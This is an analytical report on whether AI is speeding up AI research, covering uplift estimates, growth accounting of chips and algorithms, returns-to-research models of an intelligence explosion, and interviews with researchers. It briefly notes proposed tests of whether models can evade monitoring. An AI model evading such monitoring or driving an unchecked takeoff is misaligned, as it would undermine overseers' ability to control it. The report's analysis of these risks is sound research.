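The weak point is the assumption that new code is as good as old code, because AI systems tend to write more lines for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the uplift from the simplest formula falls from 2.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models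 don't seem much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Some code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, may have almost no value, and people may write it because working with agents is fun. The formulas assume that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps the research, but people who misjudge whether AI is helping them, as the developers in METR's first trial did, can't be relied on to do that.

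Anthropic's figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If engineers who build products account for most of the growth, the figure is weak evidence that research has sped up.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double what a researcher at Anthropic produces, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who also worked on the 2025 trial. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa has drawn too much from one measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has grown only about 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess. Both positions seem reasonable on the public evidence. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling old and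 new code, removing every line that the program can do without, and comparing how much is left.

A more recent figure makes the derivation less useful. In its October securities filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae. The simplest formula turns this into an uplift of 6.7. But 45 is too far from 7.4 for the cancellation to hold, so the same two equations give anything from 3.7 (at σ = 0.5) to 12 (at σ = 2). Code counts also become a poorer measure of the people directing agents as the agents write more of the code. The rise from 8 to 45 within one quarter looks more like a change in what staff let agents write, or in what the company counts, than a similar jump in useful research.

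### From uplift to the pace of progress

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't be an acceleration factor, because research also needs computing power.

Redwood Research gives a rough formula in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If uplift is 4 and the number of chips stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast. Redwood Research also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3). With Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5, it would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

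By this formula, progress doubles when uplift reaches about 5.3. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff had reported, or about 40. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the requirement between about 4 and 21, still at most about half of Anthropic's figure. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it believes that computing power is a much tighter limit or just gives little weight to its own poll. A reported uplift of 6 would be past the doubling point by the formula but far below it by Anthropic's estimate.

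These formulas also describe only the moment the extra help arrives, before faster research has used up more of the easy ideas. If Anthropic's staff truthfully reported an uplift of 4 two years in a row, with the same number of chips, their models could still improve more slowly in the second year than in the first.

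## Separating AI's contribution from chips, money and staff

A laboratory whose models improve twice as fast as they did two years ago has usually also bought more chips, hired more people and changed its training methods. Anyone who credits AI with the speedup has to estimate how much these other changes contributed.

This problem arose in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. First, the jump could have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on tests where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power on this model, which would bring later progress forward but couldn't be repeated indefinitely. (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five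 times as large.) Third, models could have begun to learn general planning skills that carry over to longer tasks. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. Todd thought a fluke or a large training run most plausible, and neither would be the start of a takeoff.

### Growth accounting

Economists who want to know why an economy grew divide the growth among inputs such as workers and machines, and attribute the rest to better technology. They call this growth accounting. A similar calculation works for AI if we measure better algorithms as Epoch AI does, by how much less computing power they need to reach the same capability. Then

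effective computing power = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Yearly gains multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(total gain) = log(gain in computing power) + log(gain in efficiency)

Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold. Effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year, with chips contributing about a third of the growth (log 2.5 / log 15) and algorithms two thirds. At double the pace, it would grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. If computing power still grows 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 225 / 2.5 = 90-fold, which means algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast as before (log 90 / log 6).

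These inputs are illustrative, and published estimates of efficiency vary widely. The table repeats the calculation for three of those estimates, assuming 2.5-fold growth in chips in each case.

| Efficiency gain per year now | Efficiency gain per year needed to double the pace | How much faster algorithmic progress must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22.5-fold | 2.8 times |
| 6-fold | 90-fold | 2.5 times |
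| 10-fold | 250-fold | 2.4 times |

The yearly gain needed depends heavily on the estimate, but the last column hardly changes. So a claim that AI progress has doubled while chips grew as usual implies that algorithms are improving around two and a half times as fast as before. If algorithms instead kept improving at their usual rate, chips would have to grow 37.5-fold a year (225 / 6) to produce the doubling. A company could manage that for one model by moving chips from other uses, but not year after year.

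### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year. Growth in the industry's chip supply has therefore slowed while AI progress seems to have sped up, so chips are a poor explanation for the apparent speedup across the field. They could still explain faster progress at a single company, which can outgrow the industry by buying a larger share of the chips.

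Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by an estimated factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI attributes this largely to newer chips and expects the growth to slow. A laboratory whose capacity grew at this rate could run several times as many research agents as a year earlier, so AI would do more research because of chips, even if the agents were no better.

The figure of 6 for efficiency comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, as the ECI does, and estimates how much computing power successive models needed to reach the same score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates, from 3-fold a year for pretraining to 10-fold for the whole training process. It also reports that the cost of training a model to match GPT-2's pretraining performance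 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The tenfold estimate includes reinforcement learning, which the threefold one leaves out. Treating the threefold estimate as the old rate and the tenfold one as the new rate would therefore falsely suggest that the pace of algorithmic progress had more than doubled (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1).

### Kaplan's figures

Outsiders have to guess how much computing power companies use for training. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had usually been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.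 A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

If outsiders think a model took five times as many operations to train as it did, they underestimate its efficiency fivefold. An error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the growth rate. But if the overestimate has grown over time, algorithms have been improving faster than the published figures suggest.

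Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This is good evidence that bigger training runs aren't the main cause of progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause, since people also invent better algorithms and need chips to test them. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

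The post also includes Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's figures in November and proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

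机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). It then fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for the company's best internal model in November. Some of that speedup may come from comparing older models by release date with an internal model that Anthropic has only just finished.

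Kaplan objects to using loss as the main limit. It misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because customers don't pay for low loss. And a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track:

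- a capability index measured after all training is finished
- tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of the work still involves people

Attribution depends on the last item, which is also the hardest to measure.

### A new method that works once

Kaplan's data also show how much a new training method can raise a model's score without better pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first full reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, and the later model scores 10.5 points higher. AI agents were far too weak in 2024 to have done much of the work behind o1, so people can produce a large jump by themselves.

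Progress on the ECI has also been faster since then. Epoch AI estimates it at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use reasoning. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic's recent acceleration might be this same change arriving late. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused Anthropic's doubling, one might expect it to have come on top of the earlier one, leaving the leading models improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

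This is a serious alternative, and the ECI data alone can't rule it out. The loss data count against it for OpenAI, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can't directly lower a model's pretraining loss. Something else, such as larger training runs, better data or better algorithms, must have made OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026, possibly with AI's help. The loss data are weaker evidence against this alternative for Anthropic, whose loss began to fall only about twice as fast, compared with seven times for OpenAI.

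### Where chips and algorithms overlap

Growth accounting treats chips and algorithms as separate, but some algorithms save more computing power when they run on more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the Transformer cuts the computing power needed, compared with the older LSTM network design, about 6-fold in tiny training runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. By extrapolation, the saving was about 91-fold at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017. A laboratory can therefore become more efficient by buying chips, even if nobody invents a better algorithm.

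Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could separate efficiency gains due to better algorithms from those due to scale. Suppose its 2025 model took 1 × 10^25 operations to train and its 2026 model took 3 × 10^25. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10 × 10^25, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company then trains a smaller model with the new algorithms and the 2025 amount of computing power. If matching that model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain with computing power held constant is 2.5-fold, and the rest came from scale. Davidson guesses that scale biases real measurements only slightly, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, and asks them to publish the data.

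Growth accounting may also make the opposite error and credit chips with some of what AI did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep larger and faster clusters of chips busy. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips' theoretical speed both this year and last year, but without new software the figure would have dropped to 20 percent. Outsiders would see more computing power and no algorithmic progress, although the software doubled what the chips achieved. AI agents now do a lot of this software work.

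### Chips count twice

Even an exact figure for algorithmic progress would not show how much came from AI and how much from people or the chips that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a product. A laboratory can therefore speed up its research by buying more chips for experiments, even if its final training runs stay the same size.

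Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by what the laboratory spends on each. The weights are right if the laboratory spends its money sensibly. Suppose staff cost a third of the budget and grow 2.5-fold a year, which is within the estimated range of 2 to 3 for frontier laboratories from 2023 to 2025. Chips for experiments cost the other two thirds and grow 3.3-fold, an Epoch AI estimate from earlier in 2026. Research effort then grows threefold a year:

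2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0

Efficiency could improve faster without any contribution from AI, simply because a company started hiring or buying chips faster. Outsiders wouldn't know, because they can't see how the company divides its budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend running models for their own research, but they quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

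METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that chips for experiments matter too. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. Tadepalli estimates that counting those chips separately reduces AI's share to under half.

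Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress, labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, gives a rough way to separate AI's contribution from that of chips. If effective labour and research chips both triple, research goes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80 percent included the effect of those extra chips, AI's share would be about 44 percent (55 percent of 80 percent).

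The argument starts from an incentive, so testing it requires figures on what Anthropic actually bought. Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates computing power in September, but settling the question would take several years of data. Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether to attribute progress to AI or to the chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, one could fairly attribute their effect to AI, since Anthropic would have bought fewer without it. But counting the effect this way would not support a claim that progress would keep compounding without more chips.

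### Tests that could isolate AI's part

Laboratories get strong models at different times, so researchers can compare those that have one with those that don't yet. Suppose one laboratory starts using a strong research agent in March and another gets an equally good one in September. If AI is what speeds up research, the first laboratory should speed up months before the second. Subtracting the second laboratory's change from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a newly published training method.

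Nostalgebraist's comparison is a rough version of this test, and its result casts some doubt on the claim that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI was making engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI helped both equally, both should have sped up. But the two also differ in chips, staff and methods, and smaller laboratories can rent models nearly as good as the leaders' own. A clean comparison needs a laboratory that resembles Anthropic in everything except its access to AI, which may not exist.

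Timing within one company gives another test, because AI's help has to come before the progress it is meant to explain. In February 2026 the median Anthropic researcher in an informal survey said that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. By Redwood Research's formula, algorithms would then improve about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Redwood Research attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast (2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3). That is far short of the threefold pace that Mythos Preview seemed to show two months later. Mythos Preview can't have contributed much to its own training either. Todd therefore doubted that AI's help explained the jump.

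The same method could show whether research speeds up in the months after a lab releases a strong model internally. But outsiders don't know when staff got each model, and new models now arrive so often that their effects overlap. Anthropic's pace may also soon change for a reason unrelated to these releases. Its chief executive announced on November 30, according to 机器之心, that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

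The most direct test would be to withhold AI from randomly chosen research teams. METR has done this with individual programming tasks, but no frontier laboratory seems to have published a trial with whole research projects. In such a trial, the teams without AI would fall behind, and METR's experience suggests that many people would refuse to take part. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying how much human labour and computing power each team gets, or replacing the human labour with AI labour to save money. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

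A company could also run a milder trial by giving a new model to some teams a few weeks before others. Anthropic may soon have an opportunity to do this, because Kaplan supports a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, so that staff can test it for safety. If the company randomly chose when each team's wait ended, it could measure what the new model adds. A few days would probably be too short to see an effect on finished research, but a few weeks might be enough.

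Finally, a company could trace the source of its improvements by recording, for each change that went into a new model, whether a person or an AI system proposed it, who designed the experiment, and how much computing power the change saved. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads isn't a substitute, because one good idea can matter more than many routine tasks.

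Such records would still need careful reading. Improvements interact, so their separate savings may not add up to the total, and a change that saves little in a small test can save a lot in a full training run. If Claude finds an improvement that a researcher would have found two months later, its contribution is the two months, not the whole improvement. Companies also keep these records secret because rivals could copy the ideas in them. Access alone might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

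## Testing whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, it may be a single step. Suppose a laboratory's cumulative research doubles every year because it keeps hiring, and each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of its software. Its researchers then get an AI tool that makes them twice as productive, but the tool itself never improves. If we count all the research done so far as 1, the totals after one, two and three years would have been 2, 4 and 8 without the tool. With it they are 3, 7 and 15, because each year adds twice as much research. Efficiency, which used to double every year, now rises 3-fold in the first year, 2.3-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third. On a logarithmic scale, progress is 58 percent faster than it was before the tool in the first year, 22 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third.

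The tool doubles productivity throughout, but most of the acceleration disappears because each improvement takes more research to find than the last. In a takeoff, the research also improves the tool, fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

### The simplest model

The simplest model assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips never changes. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can then do twice as much research a month. Efficiency in turn depends on all the research done so far:

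efficiency = (cumulative research)^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. It determines how long each doubling of efficiency takes:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling needs the same factor again, but starts from a larger total. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
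3. The AI workforce now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

The table shows how long the first five doublings take, in months, if the first takes six.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20 |

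Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. At r = 0.7, progress still slows down. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Efficiency would reach a thousand times its starting level after 26 months and become infinite three months later. Efficiency can't become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point. The model can't be used to predict when, and efficiency could rise a good deal before then.

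### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency and found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures gives r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

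Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson made one in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, and Davidson and Houlden made another for it that year. Ho and Whitfill published two with Epoch AI, also in 2025, and Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
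| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. How far r exceeds 1 also matters. If the first doubling takes six months, the doubling times add up to less than two years at r = 1.89 but more than eleven years at r = 1.07. A takeoff at r = 1.07 would be hard to tell from ordinary progress for most of a decade.

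The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If we also count the chips that run experiments, effort grew about threefold a year, according to the earlier calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Tadepalli's efficiency figure then gives an r of 0.84 (0.92 / 1.10), and progress would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold growth in both effort and efficiency, which makes r exactly 1. Three reasonable readings of similar data therefore put r below, at and above 1, the point where progress starts to compound.

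Even a precise estimate would describe research that people mostly did themselves, and r could be different once AI does it.

Tadepalli adds a second condition because, in the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a brilliant researcher. In his model, better efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, while better capability lets them do tasks that only people could do before. If only efficiency improves, the growing number of AI researchers still depends on people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Progress therefore compounds only if the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability both exceed 1.

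To estimate the capability returns, he combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

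Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the combinations, so Tadepalli considers it the likely bottleneck.

 

But if models improve more slowly at choosing research directions than at the tasks in METR's tests, capability could be the bottleneck. Knowing how fast efficiency grows at frontier laboratories would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion happens, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

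### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. In Redwood Research's formula, research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55, so doubling the AI workforce without adding such chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8 (1 / 0.55). At r = 1.5, which produces an explosion in the table, the second doubling would take 6.5 months instead of 4.8, and progress would slow down.

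But more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, doubling efficiency doubles the number they can run, and the threshold for r falls back to 1. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, the efficiency gain doesn't let the laboratory run more of them. The threshold therefore lies between 1 and 1.8, depending on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for language models is above 1.8.

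*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on whether the speed-up feeds on itself as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

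### How much each new model has to help

The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't true yet. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that works while people are still involved. Progress compounds without outside help if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

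They assume that returns to research equal 1. From the relation between computing power and the ECI, they estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To meet the condition, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 percent (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

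Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may not have helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. That is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16), well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

An uplift of about 12 over those 16 points would have met the condition. The reported uplift was 4, an average gain of 9 percent a point. That figure is probably an overestimate, and it covers only people's productivity. Applying Redwood Research's exponent for labour reduces the gain to about 5 percent a point. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added 17 percent, which is enough. The result also depends on r. With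 Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, each point has to add only 8 percent, so even the 9 percent average would be enough.

This calculation gives companies something specific to measure, namely how much more research they get from each additional point, but it doesn't settle whether progress was compounding in 2026.

A company could also meet the condition for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and expect AI to cause some because it helps more with certain parts of model training than with others. For example, if a program uses 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. Agents may make such gains quickly in the year they first get good at this work, and then run out. Progress in that year would look like the beginning of a takeoff.

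### Delay and losses

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop much as epidemiologists treat an infection. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. In the same way, AI progress feeds on itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives until the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a new model could raise research productivity by 10 percent, but people reject or never use 30 percent of what it contributes, so the laboratory keeps a gain of 7 percent. If the next improvement is 5 percent harder to find, R is 1.4 and the gains grow. If the laboratory can use only 40 percent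 of the model's contributions, R falls to 0.8 and the gains shrink. A company could therefore start a takeoff by reviewing AI's work faster, without changing the model.

In the basic model, more money and chips speed up the discovery of improvements and the exhaustion of easy ones equally, so they can raise the pace of progress without changing R. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

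The start of a takeoff is hard to see because each improvement takes time to speed up further research. If R is 1.4 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool, its effect grows at most 1.4-fold every six months, or about twofold a year. At R = 1.1, doubling takes more than three and a half years. Hiring more researchers can't make the effect grow faster than this unless the company also shortens the cycle. A training run alone can take three months or more, but in the table for r = 1.5, the fifth doubling takes only 2.4 months. By then, a laboratory would need to improve existing models without training each successor from scratch.

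R can also fall back below 1 as problems get harder, and rise again after a breakthrough. It can be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 at every company, because an improvement at one company may speed up research at another. One company's data might therefore show no takeoff even when the field as a whole is in one.

Burtsev's simulations use invented values because nobody has measured a, χ or σ at a laboratory. They are useful mainly as a warning that AI can speed up progress without a self-amplifying loop. In one simulation, R never reaches 1, but AI's help still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

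### The case for compounding

Chan and Winter's article has 22 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Its main argument is that AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems match experts at AI research, one developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming the systems cost about as much to run as today's. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

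Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. For example, computer chips ran the tools used to design new chips. But people still had to do much of the work, and factories took years to build. AI researchers can use a software improvement almost immediately, and AI is taking over a growing share of their tasks. AI research is also unusually suitable for automation because it happens on computers, it often has clear measures of success, and the companies that want to automate it are experts in it.

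Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months, a tenfold rise takes about 19 months at r = 1.9 and about 50 months at r = 1.2. For the rise to take a year and a half at r = 1.2, the first doubling after automation would have to take about two months. A first doubling that fast may be reasonable if millions of AI researchers suddenly start work, but the speed has to come from the size of the new workforce, not from r alone.

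They also point out that progress would slow dramatically if laboratories had a tenth as many researchers or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast, which suggests that more and faster researchers would speed it up. This is good evidence that laboratories need their current researchers, but weaker evidence about what ten times as many would achieve, because adding researchers may help less once a laboratory has no spare chips for them to use.

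They are more cautious about the remaining obstacles. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, though models can learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the answers. They found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to trigger one but were probably approaching it.

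### The case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts most of the facts in that argument but expects a different result. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, he agrees that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research. He thinks each round of the loop will lose so much to friction that, in retrospect, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

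Lambert's argument is mostly about what the best researchers do. An agent can lower a model's test loss or raise its score on one benchmark, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in achieving that gain without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

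Lambert also doubts that ten thousand agents can work usefully on one problem. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can find good work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 to 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same difficulty soon. People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, so he counts company politics as another obstacle, though a minor one.

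He writes, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Larger models, reasoning models and now coding agents have each brought a burst of progress. He thinks agents will make the industry extremely good at improving known methods, but that the next burst will need a new idea, which agents are unlikely to supply.

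Lambert is probably right about parallel agents, at least while people choose their tasks. The comparison with AutoML is weaker, because AutoML searched among options that people had listed in advance, while agents can write new programs. His prediction of linear progress is also unclear without a scale. A straight line on the ECI means that efficiency multiplies by the same factor every year, which is the r = 1 row of the table. If he means that efficiency itself will grow in a straight line, he is predicting a severe slowdown, which had not appeared by November.

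Both sides expect AI to do most of the routine work. They disagree about whether it will also learn to choose good research directions, and about how much the routine work is worth if it doesn't. There is little evidence on this. AI has improved on both Anthropic's test of next steps and METR's test of evaluation design, but each test covers a small part of the job.

### What researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

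Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so many participants were worried about something they weren't sure would happen. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

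Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and tend to attract believers. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said people who raise the subject at a university risk looking like crackpots.

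These numbers don't show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through others' recommendations, and had one person do most of the transcript coding. The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026.

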